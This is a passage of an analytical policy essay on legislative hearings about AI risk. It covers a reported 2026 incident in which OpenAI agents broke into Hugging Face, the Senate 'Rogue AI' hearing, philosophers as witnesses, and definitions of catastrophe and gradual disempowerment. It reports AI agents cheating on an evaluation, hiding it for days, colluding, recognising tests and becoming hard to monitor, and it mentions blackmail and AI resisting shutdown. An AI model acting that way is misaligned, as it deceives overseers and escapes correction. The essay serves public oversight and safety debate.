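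Two other senators wrote to Altman in the same week. In a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), Blumenthal objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was even harder to audit. TechSpot reported that he asked for answers by 24 September. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models.

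In a short public reply, an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Neither OpenAI nor Hawley appears to have published answers to the 16 questions. Hawley's letter was a request, not a subpoena, so OpenAI was not legally required to answer.

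Hawley said his investigation would cover the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", CyberScoop reported. Logs and emails are excellent evidence about the hack, but much weaker evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September, one day before OpenAI's answers were due. Altman declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Those meetings produced no public record. All five witnesses took an oath, but none worked for OpenAI, so nobody present could say from direct knowledge why the company had let the test continue.

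Chris Painter, METR's president, told the subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He said that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it, and that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of this effort. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports his broader warning that agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work so quickly and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

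Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. A senator could support all of these requests without believing that AI threatens civilisation.

Daniel Kokotajlo went much further. He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He gave them about a 50% chance of automating it by the end of 2028. He said that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that automated research would involve groups hundreds of times larger. People at the companies would then resemble a board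 of directors, he said, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on.

He gave three reasons to expect that misalignment will become harder to notice:

- AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon tell researchers little about behaviour elsewhere.
- Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, and these notes are becoming less informative.
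- AI systems are becoming better hackers than people, which could help them to hide evidence of what they have done.

Kokotajlo called for far more transparency, and complained that METR had been allowed to study only one of several incidents. He also wanted the government to intervene so that AI companies use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for this, and suggested 10% as an example. The Hugging Face incident supports his call for transparency well, because there are known events that no outsider has examined. It gives weaker support to reducing research computing, which also depends on his forecast that automated research is close and his judgement that companies would do it unsafely.

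Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, supported part of Kokotajlo's case. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn. Researchers had found in the previous year that one OpenAI model's reasoning was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand it. Hobbhahn said he knew of no reliable technical solution. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and wanted independent evaluators inside companies while they develop and use their models.

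Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said courts could already apply state negligence and product liability law to harm caused by AI agents, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal hacking laws are harder to use because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the crime. Ohm recommended strict liability, meaning legal responsibility without proof of carelessness, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He told Tech Policy Press that without new legislation the courts would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

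The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If the case is not dismissed, the group may be able to obtain internal documents that OpenAI has not given to Congress.

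The fifth witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker used an AI system to quickly try thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial equipment, but it made attacks faster and easier. Because a human was behind the Monterrey attack, it is evidence of misuse, not of agents abandoning their instructions. The hearing's title covered both, and a committee writing rules will need to separate them.

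Hawley pressed hardest on liability, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that is close to strict liability, but the bill he announced the day before would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. An injured person would have to prove recklessness, which could be difficult without the kind of records Hawley was still trying to obtain.

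Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. He and Blumenthal rejected voluntary promises as a substitute for law. Blumenthal mocked the White House's "morally binding" agreement with AI companies, signed the day before, because a company could decide to stop being bound. He also promoted a bill he and Hawley had sponsored to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control.

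Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were stuck "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that a government which so tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. This was a useful challenge to Ernst and Peters, who had both assumed that China would be reckless. But his point bears more on whether China would accept limits than on whether its systems would be safe, because a government can want control and still fail to keep it. Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

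### New York, Australia and later steps in Washington

On 5 October the New York City Council questioned AI companies under oath. One company did not attend even though the council had subpoenaed it, whereas Hawley had only invited Altman. On 6 October an Australian parliamentary hearing dealt with a breach of the online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Ordinary patients use that portal, while Hugging Face mainly serves software developers.

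The Congressional Internet Caucus held a panel, not a hearing, on liability for rogue agents on 13 October. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group, described the incident as part of a training run that lasted from May to July. Painter, by contrast, had described a cybersecurity evaluation. Both accounts may be accurate for different parts of the events, but outsiders cannot be sure without an official timeline.

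On 18 November Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to the head of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force to ask for strong security standards for autonomous agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The incidents they cited included rogue AI disrupting banking services. A software problem at JPMorgan Chase had interfered with some of its banking services that same week. The day before the letter, the country's top homeland security official had blamed the recent outages on ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. If the senators meant the JPMorgan outage, they may have blamed AI for an ordinary failure. Now that agents do break into systems, people will also suspect them of failures they didn't cause, and investigators will have to check whether an agent was involved.

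### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The Hugging Face incident shows that some current AI agents will leave their assigned task, work together without permission and try to hide what they have done, even outside a laboratory demonstration. When Clark told the House about Claude's blackmail in June 2025, he could stress that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use, but committees no longer have that reassurance.

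One internal model was involved in nearly all of the July attack, but other evidence makes it less likely that the attack happened because that model was unusually badly behaved. In a May 2026 report, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and it had studied internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Kokotajlo also told the Senate that the agents in the attack had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable scores on alignment tests. If so, the tests gave OpenAI no warning of the attack.

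The incidents also reveal a weakness in oversight that does not depend on how dangerous AI becomes. In the United States, outsiders still see mostly what a company chooses to show them. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI noted that no federal agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate. They compared this with air crashes, after which the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and question staff. The European Union already requires companies to report some AI incidents, and OpenAI has used that process for an incident involving a German wiki, Stan reported.

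Companies have promised to give outside evaluators more access. METR is now examining Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as the first of its "embedded evaluators", who are supposed to have access comparable to an employee's. But Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has publicly argued against such ties. A committee should ask who pays the evaluator and what the evaluator may publish without permission.

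None of this is a forecast of catastrophe. For example, 700 attackers among 10,000 agents does not mean that 7% of AI agents will turn to hacking, because the agents were exchanging messages and so did not choose independently. They were also taking a hacking test, which may have made them much more inclined to break into systems than agents that book travel or check invoices.

METR judged in its May report that current agents could not take over, because they lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The July incident fits that judgement, since the agents caused a serious breach but OpenAI identified them and outsiders could reconstruct much of what they had done. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that successfully hid its tracks would not appear in any list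 of incidents.

The agents' goal was apparently to get a better score without anyone noticing how, and METR did not describe any plan to gain power over people. A sceptic can fairly call this large-scale cheating that better isolation and better tests would fix. Kokotajlo would reply that a harmless goal is no protection if a far more capable system hides its methods in the same way while designing its own successor. The July evidence cannot settle this disagreement because it comes from one generation of models. Investigators could learn more by repeating the test on newer models after OpenAI's repairs, and by checking whether the same concealment appears in work unrelated to hacking.

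## Philosophers as witnesses

Kokotajlo and the sceptics disagree partly about whether a conclusion about future AI follows from what the agents did in July, and what else one has to assume to reach it. Engineers can tell a committee what a system did and how they built it. Philosophers know no more about that than other outsiders, but they are trained to separate questions that people confuse and to check whether arguments work.

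An exchange at the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 shows where this could help. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked AI executives to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, who leads policy development at OpenAI, did not know, and thought it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," Dwyer said, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports that Dwyer also said companies should train only models for which they can make "an extremely strong case" that people will stay in control.

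A philosopher would notice that this standard makes the number more important. If 1% is too high, somebody has to show that the real figure is lower, and OpenAI's witness had just said the figure was unknown. Menin could have asked what figure would be low enough, who should set it, and what counts as an extremely strong case.

Menin also raised Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. Altman and Dwyer contradict each other only if Altman's "bad things" include catastrophes. Fraud, lost jobs and extinction differ in who suffers them, whether those people agreed to the risk, and whether anyone could recover afterwards. A witness who distinguishes these harms can spare a committee much confusion.

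Philosophers also test arguments for validity. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. A valid argument can still have false premises, so a committee cannot use this test to determine whether AI is dangerous, but members can use it to identify which claims they need to check with scientists.

Congress seldom asks philosophers for help with AI. Stan listed three speakers for Sanders's private briefing in September 2026, and none was a philosopher. Even the Senate hearing called "The Philosophy of AI" had only one philosopher as a witness.

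### The hearing of November 2023

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, one of whose subcommittees later held the "Rogue AI" hearing, met on 8 November 2023. Its chairman, Gary Peters (2023), argued in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* that Congress could not respond to AI with piecemeal policy and technological fixes alone, and also had to examine history, ethics and the country's values.

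The philosopher was Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh, who studies how technology changes people's habits and character. The other witnesses were Margaret Hu, who teaches constitutional law at William & Mary Law School, and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize the following year. All three testified under oath. Peters told them they could exceed the time limit when answering his own broad questions, since professors like to expand on their answers.

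### Vallor on power and self-government

Vallor started from the democratic principle that nobody may justifiably hold power over free people's basic liberties and opportunities if those people have no say in it, cannot see it and cannot hold it to account. Some AI systems have this kind of power, for example when employers use them to choose whom to hire or courts use them to judge who is a bail risk. A democracy therefore has to govern these systems. Vallor (2023), in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, limits the argument to AI that affects basic liberties and opportunities, and says many uses of AI do not.

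In her view, people make a power legitimate by governing it together, through laws, professional standards, shared norms and, to a lesser extent, market incentives. She thought the United States had not yet done this for AI, sometimes because there were no rules but more often because nobody was enforcing the existing ones.

Anyone who rejects her conclusion has to reject one of the premises. A defender of the industry might fairly reply that customers consent to a chatbot by choosing it, but job applicants do not choose a hiring system they never see.

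Vallor's second argument was that AI can weaken people's confidence in their own ability to govern. If scientists and executives keep saying that machines will soon be wiser than humans, people may come to think they should leave hard decisions to machines. She found the same worry in Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of automated control and warned in 1954 against handing responsibility to machines. Her main modern example was Altman, who had described humanity as the "biological bootloader" for a higher form of intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer.) She also objected to calling a system "superhuman" for beating people at many tasks, because that use of the word leaves out conscience, love and the ability to take responsibility.

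Vallor had less evidence for this second argument. She cited surveys showing that young people had lost faith in democracy, but said that AI was not the cause. She predicted that AI would make matters worse, and a committee could ask what research has since found.

Vallor drew on John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, to criticise AI companies. Their leaders warned of existential risk but said regulation would slow their efforts to prevent it. She thought this resembled absolute monarchs' offer of protection in return for unchecked power. Locke had mocked people who took care to avoid polecats and foxes but thought it safe to be eaten by lions. Vallor also cited Jean-Jacques Rousseau's remark that people can live peacefully in dungeons too.

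Locke's point is a good reason to refuse the bargain, but it does not show the danger is imaginary, since a king who wanted unchecked power could still be right about an enemy at the border.

Vallor called many claims about existential risk "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound" and thought that companies used them to distract from harms they were already causing. Several companies had cut their ethics teams in 2022 and 2023 and then sought public or charitable money to study the risks of future models. But she did not press this argument. If AI really did threaten humanity, she said, the worst response would be to believe that nobody could control it. She also thought that AI might make people less able to manage nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered diseases, and that optimists who saw no grave threat were mistaken.

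A philosopher has no special authority on whether a claim is scientifically unsound, because that depends on evidence. The evidence has changed since 2023, most obviously with the Hugging Face break-in. Some of the warnings also come from people with no company to protect. Russell and Bengio work at universities, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. At the same hearing, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their advanced products needed regulation. Vallor could reply that a company can welcome regulation in general while resisting each particular rule, and Altman's change of position on licensing gives her some support.

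She blamed Congress more than companies. She wrote that if a dog chases a child on a bicycle, she blames the owner who failed to leash it, and she compared Congress to that owner. She wanted developers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before releasing it, independent auditors to keep checking high-risk systems after release, and injured people to have better ways to seek redress.

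Vallor cited steamboats to show that legislators can regulate a technology that experts do not fully understand. In the nineteenth century, steamboat boilers exploded for reasons that engineers often could not explain. Congress began to regulate steamboats in 1838, but its first attempts fell short, and a real safety culture took decades to develop. The example is good evidence for Vallor's point, but Congress had decades to learn because each explosion killed only the people nearby. The precedent is much less reassuring if the first serious AI accident could destroy civilisation.

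### Hu on the Constitution, Acemoglu on history

Hu (2023), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, wrote that either the law governs AI or AI governs the law. She compared AI with constitutional law and found three "opaque boxes" in each. It can be hard to see what the designers intended, how people interpret the result, and how applying it affects society. But constitutional law's commitments to principles such as equality and due process are explicit, while an AI system's commitments are hidden in its design, and even its developers may not notice them.

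Hu thought this was changing the relationship between citizens and the state. People used to claim their rights directly from the government. Now technology companies and AI systems stand between them. When an automated system denies someone a benefit, that person may be unable to find out why or whom to challenge.

Her statement that AI "is a philosophy" is too loose to test, since a spam filter and a chatbot share no doctrine. Her argument depends only on the narrower claim that a designer's choices can decide questions about people's rights, and that the people affected cannot contest those choices. William & Mary, her university, reported her advice that lawmakers who see AI only as a technology risk missing its effect on society.

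Acemoglu told the senators that the first hundred years of the Industrial Revolution, which many people think of as the beginning of modern prosperity, were "simply awful" for British workers. Their real incomes stagnated while their hours grew longer and their health got worse. Life improved after 1850 because companies began to use technology in ways that helped workers, and because workers gained the vote and legal protection.

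He made a similar argument about the United States in *Written Testimony* (Acemoglu, 2023), attributing more than half of the rise in American wage inequality, and perhaps as much as three quarters, to automation. Automation was also rapid in the three decades after the Second World War, but new technology in that period also created new tasks for workers. He wanted developers to aim for this again, for instance with tools that help electricians diagnose rare faults.

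British workers won their reforms partly because employers needed their labour. If AI could do nearly all work, workers today would lose that leverage, and the comparison with the nineteenth century would be much less reassuring. Acemoglu did not address this possibility because he believed AGI was not feasible within the next several decades. Kokotajlo has since told the Senate that progress could be much faster. A committee that calls Acemoglu again should ask whether he still holds his 2023 view, and what he would recommend if it were wrong.

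### What the senators asked

The transcript published by Adkins (2023), in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, shows eight senators speaking. Only one asked about the end of humanity. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, said he had been reading science fiction, and that a few smart people were warning that AI might destroy the country or humanity. He asked the witnesses to "just speak to that". (Adkins calls Johnson the committee's ranking member, but the witness list of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee names Rand Paul.)

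Vallor replied that AI was accelerating existing problems such as inequality, and that regulation had made flying safer than driving. Johnson said that regulating transport was "completely different" from regulating something that learns and may become self-aware. This was close to the objection about steamboats, and it deserved an answer. But in the same turn Johnson moved on to the job prospects of college graduates. He left soon afterwards, and nobody asked again whether AI could destroy humanity.

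Vallor gave a more useful answer to a narrower question from Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former computer programmer, who asked when an AI system's accuracy should matter more than its efficiency. Vallor said it depends on the setting, and that accuracy matters far more in life-and-death decisions that cannot be undone. Someone drafting a bill could use this distinction to decide which systems need the strictest tests.

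Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked how to prevent the misuse of AI in biology and nuclear technology. Vallor thought some bad actors would always get hold of AI, so she suggested deterring misuse and having companies report incidents as an early warning. Much of the rest of the hearing was about harms already under way. Laphonza Butler of California asked about wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked about privacy law. Hawley spent the first part of his turn on whistleblowers' claims about immigration enforcement, then asked where to draw the line on AI in hiring.

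Peters asked each witness to name the one thing the government should do. Hu wanted to amend the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to cover discrimination by automated systems. Vallor proposed penalising companies that innovate carelessly and perhaps capping the liability of careful ones. Acemoglu suggested an agency like the National Institutes of Health to fund AI that helps workers and citizens.

He also asked what was missing from the debate. Vallor said that people talk about AI as if it were a natural force, when every system is the result of human decisions. Hu questioned whether companies still accepted that the law comes before other kinds of power. (The transcript prints her answer under Acemoglu's name, although Peters had just called on her.)

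### A philosopher whose inquiry led to a statute

A philosopher can have far more influence when given more time and a defined task. In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, the British government asked the moral philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. Ministers appointed the committee, so the inquiry was not a parliamentary hearing. The committee's 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a developmental biologist and a theologian.

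The public argument was largely about when human life begins. Warnock's committee decided that this looked like a question of fact, but that any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. Its 1984 report instead considered how people ought to treat an embryo. The committee concluded that embryos deserved some legal protection, but that scientists could study them for up to 14 days after fertilisation with a licence from a new public body.

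The limit had a biological basis. At about 15 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future axis, and after that it can no longer split into twins. The limit was also easy to enforce because, as Warnock liked to point out, everyone can count to 14.

Her committee did not reach moral agreement. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research. In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval to a bill that would have stopped the research, but the bill ran out of time. Parliament adopted the 14-day limit and the licensing body in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, after a vote in which the parties let members follow their consciences. Other philosophers, including R. M. Hare, criticised the inquiry for relying too much on people's moral feelings.

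Warnock replaced a question that Parliament could not settle with one it could vote on. Congress might do something similar with AI. Its members could disagree about whether a machine can truly think and still decide what a company must show before it lets AI systems build their successors. But they would need a limit that inspectors can observe as easily as a count of days, and so far AI has nothing as simple.

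### Are there moral experts?

One objection to calling philosophers is that nobody is an expert on right and wrong the way an engineer is an expert on bridges. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1952 that moral philosophers have no special information about what is right. People can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but they have no independent way to check a philosopher's record on morality. Philosophers also disagree, so a legislator who wanted to defer would first have to choose whom to defer to. And legislators are elected to make these judgements themselves.

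Some experimental evidence supports this scepticism. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people a series of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order should not affect what is right, but it influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, even when the philosophers specialised in ethics.

Peter Singer answered the general objection in a 1972 article, "Moral Experts". He argued that philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments, know the main moral theories and can think about moral questions full time. He thought this made them more likely than most people to reach sound conclusions, though they could still be wrong.

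A committee does not have to accept even that much, because a witness's authority matters very little when members can test the argument themselves. If a witness claims that no one may impose a deadly risk on people who had no say, members can look for counterexamples, such as ordinary driving, and ask the witness how the principle deals with them.

This reply is weaker in practice than in principle, because a member with five minutes cannot examine every step and will probably rely on the witness's reputation for the rest. The best protection is to invite a second philosopher who disagrees with the first, and to send both written questions afterwards. Members should also notice when a philosopher moves from argument to fact, as Vallor did when she called claims about existential risk scientifically unsound.

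### Twelve possible witnesses

A balanced list would include people who fear an AI catastrophe, people who doubt it and people who think the debate is about the wrong danger. In the table, "none known" means the person has no well-known record of giving evidence to a legislature. Committee staff should check this because written submissions are easy to miss.

| Philosopher | Question to address | Position | Evidence to a legislature |
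|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Why might a capable AI system resist being shut down? | Almost any goal gives a system reasons to survive and gain resources | House of Lords |
| Toby Ord | How does AI compare with other threats to humanity? | Ranked it as the largest in his 2020 estimates | House of Lords |
| David Chalmers | Could AI that designs better AI lead to very rapid progress? | It could, unless something gets in the way | None known |
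| Joe Carlsmith | Which step in the argument for an AI takeover is weakest? | Takes the danger seriously and has set out the argument premise by premise | None known |
| David Thorstad | Is there good evidence that AI would improve itself ever faster? | Doubts it, and thinks many estimates of existential risk are too high | None known |
| Shannon Vallor | When is a company's power over citizens legitimate? | Only when citizens can govern it | US Senate, 2023 |
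| Seth Lazar | Must those who use AI to govern people explain its decisions to them? | Yes, because legitimate authority depends on it | None known |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Could many smaller harms add up to a collapse? | Yes, so policy should not focus only on a sudden takeover | None known |
| Simon Goldstein | Would legal rights for AI systems make people safer? | Rights to own property and make contracts could reduce conflict | None known |
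| William MacAskill | What do people today owe to those who will live centuries from now? | Improving the long-term future is a major moral priority | None known |
| Sven Ove Hansson | When may one group expose another to a risk? | Only within a fair arrangement that also benefits those exposed | None known |
| Émile Torres | Do the beliefs behind the race to AGI make it more dangerous? | Yes, especially the belief that machines should succeed humanity | None known |

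Carlsmith and Thorstad would work well as a pair because Carlsmith has laid out his argument in separate steps and Thorstad could say which ones he rejects. Hansson would be most useful when a committee is already considering a specific rule, since his work is about risk in general and he does not need to predict what AI will do.

A committee should also ask about money and employment. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025. Ord and MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors have paid for much of the research on existential risk. Critics can have these ties too. Thorstad used to work at an Oxford institute that received money from the same donors. These ties don't refute anyone's argument, but calling several witnesses from one network would make agreement look wider than it is.

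Some of the philosophers whose work would come up are dead. Derek Parfit, who died in 2017, argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Hans Jonas, who died in 1993, thought that when a technology might destroy humanity, people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. Vallor quoted his remark that "we need wisdom most when we believe in it least". She also quoted Langdon Winner, a political theorist who testified to Congress about nanotechnology in 2003.

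## What it would mean for AI to undermine or destroy civilisation

At the New York City Council's hearing in October 2026, Coxon warned that people would probably lose control of AI, while Dwyer spoke of the chance of a catastrophe. Comparing these statements requires knowing what each speaker counted as the bad outcome, because people could lose control of AI and survive, and a catastrophe could happen while every AI system did exactly what its user wanted, for example if the user wanted to start an epidemic.

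### The outcomes that witnesses run together

| Outcome | What it means | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human being dies | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | No, by definition |
| Global catastrophe | Very large worldwide harm | Possibly |
| Collapse with recovery | Governments, trade and infrastructure fail around the world, and survivors later rebuild them | Yes |
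| Loss of control | People can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter | It depends on what the systems then do |
| Permanent tyranny | A ruler or small group uses AI to hold power indefinitely | No, if it really is permanent |
| Gradual disempowerment | People slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them | Perhaps at first, but less and less easily |

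Several of these terms overlap. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, and a collapse from which civilisation recovers is one kind of global catastrophe. Loss of control describes a relationship between people and machines, so a witness who predicts it still has to explain what harm would follow.

Specialists define "existential" risk differently. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. She prefers to follow Toby Ord and define the risk in terms of humanity, as either its extinction or a decline in its potential to thrive from which it cannot recover.

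If machines replaced people and built a flourishing civilisation, this might not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because the machines could count as intelligent life that originated on Earth. It would be one under Kasirzadeh's, unless the machines count as part of humanity. A witness could therefore expect every human to die and still hesitate to call the outcome "existential", which would probably surprise most members of Congress.

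Both definitions also rely on "potential", which nobody can measure. A witness who says that humanity has lost most of its potential must judge what a good future would contain and predict that the loss will be permanent. Extinction is the easiest of these outcomes to define because defining it requires neither, but it is not the easiest to predict.

### Tyranny without rebellious machines

In a permanent tyranny, the AI obeys. The danger comes from the people giving it orders.

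Rulers have always needed other people to fight, keep order and pay taxes, and those people could refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even societies that committed atrocities depended on human participation, which gave people some influence and meant that regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A ruler with automated soldiers, police and officials might no longer depend on people in this way.

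This is a good reason to think AI could make a tyranny last longer. It doesn't show that the tyranny would be permanent, because rulers also die, quarrel with their allies and face foreign rivals. A witness who calls it permanent should explain what would happen to those other threats.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and his co-authors are mainly concerned with a different outcome, which could happen without a tyrant or a power-seeking AI system. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably well off.

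The economy is their clearest example. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI could do nearly all of that work more cheaply, wages would shrink and businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

No one would have to plan this. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors that did not. Employers must obey minimum-wage and safety laws when they hire people, but face few comparable rules when they use AI. Workers and companies would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change.

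Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper's argument that a gradual process could end in extinction depends on absolute disempowerment.

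Voters may fail to stop all this while they still have the power because, according to the paper, the systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, and a state that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions look after people because they need people's work. Pensioners seem to be a partial counterexample, since they still have incomes and political influence after they stop working, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and their governments still depend on those workers. Norway is another, because it remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, though most Norwegian adults still have jobs. Nobody has yet observed a democracy that hardly needs anyone's labour.

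Another assumption is that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, says that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at many jobs, they would keep much of their economic influence.

If the argument is right, testing models before release will not be enough, because every model could behave as its designers intended while people still lost influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, reaches a similar conclusion. Much of the work would have to come after release, in managing how society uses AI and making sure people can meet their needs. This would involve the congressional committees that deal with taxes and employment, which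 organised none of the best-known hearings on AI catastrophe.

### One decisive event or many smaller harms

Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out an important possibility and contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. An example is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over factories and power supplies for resources, and it removes people because they might switch it off. Each gain makes the next easier, and nobody is strong enough to stop it.

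In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller harms that interact. These harms weaken society's ability to cope until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar in that no single emission does much damage.

Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out large parts of three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Legislators already discuss all of these harms except the last few.

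Kasirzadeh's scenario develops slowly, like the gradual disempowerment Kulveit describes, but it ends in a crash that everyone would notice. Gradual disempowerment could look like an economic boom from beginning to end.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good explanation of how a collapse could become global, but it does little to explain why nobody would rebuild afterwards, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Her hypothesis is therefore more convincing as an account of global catastrophe than of existential catastrophe, and she allows for this weaker reading herself.

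She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and says regulators should look for early warning signs and critical thresholds. She does not say where the thresholds are, so a committee that accepted her argument would still have to fund a lot of research before it could write a rule.

The two hypotheses call for different institutions. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulating harms, she recommends many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

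### Three hard cases

If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus, and the pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, it would be a global catastrophe. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover. European civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed a larger share of Europe's population. The pandemic would also not involve a loss of control, because the AI would have done what its users asked. A witness who gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe may have left such a pandemic out of the figure, while the members listening assume it is included.

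A population could remain alive, healthy and increasingly prosperous but lose the ability to change its government or the rules it lives under. Kulveit and his co-authors would still call this an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who believes that only wellbeing matters could disagree, and might prefer this society to many that exist today. On Vallor's view of self-government, comfort would not make up for losing a say in how power is used.

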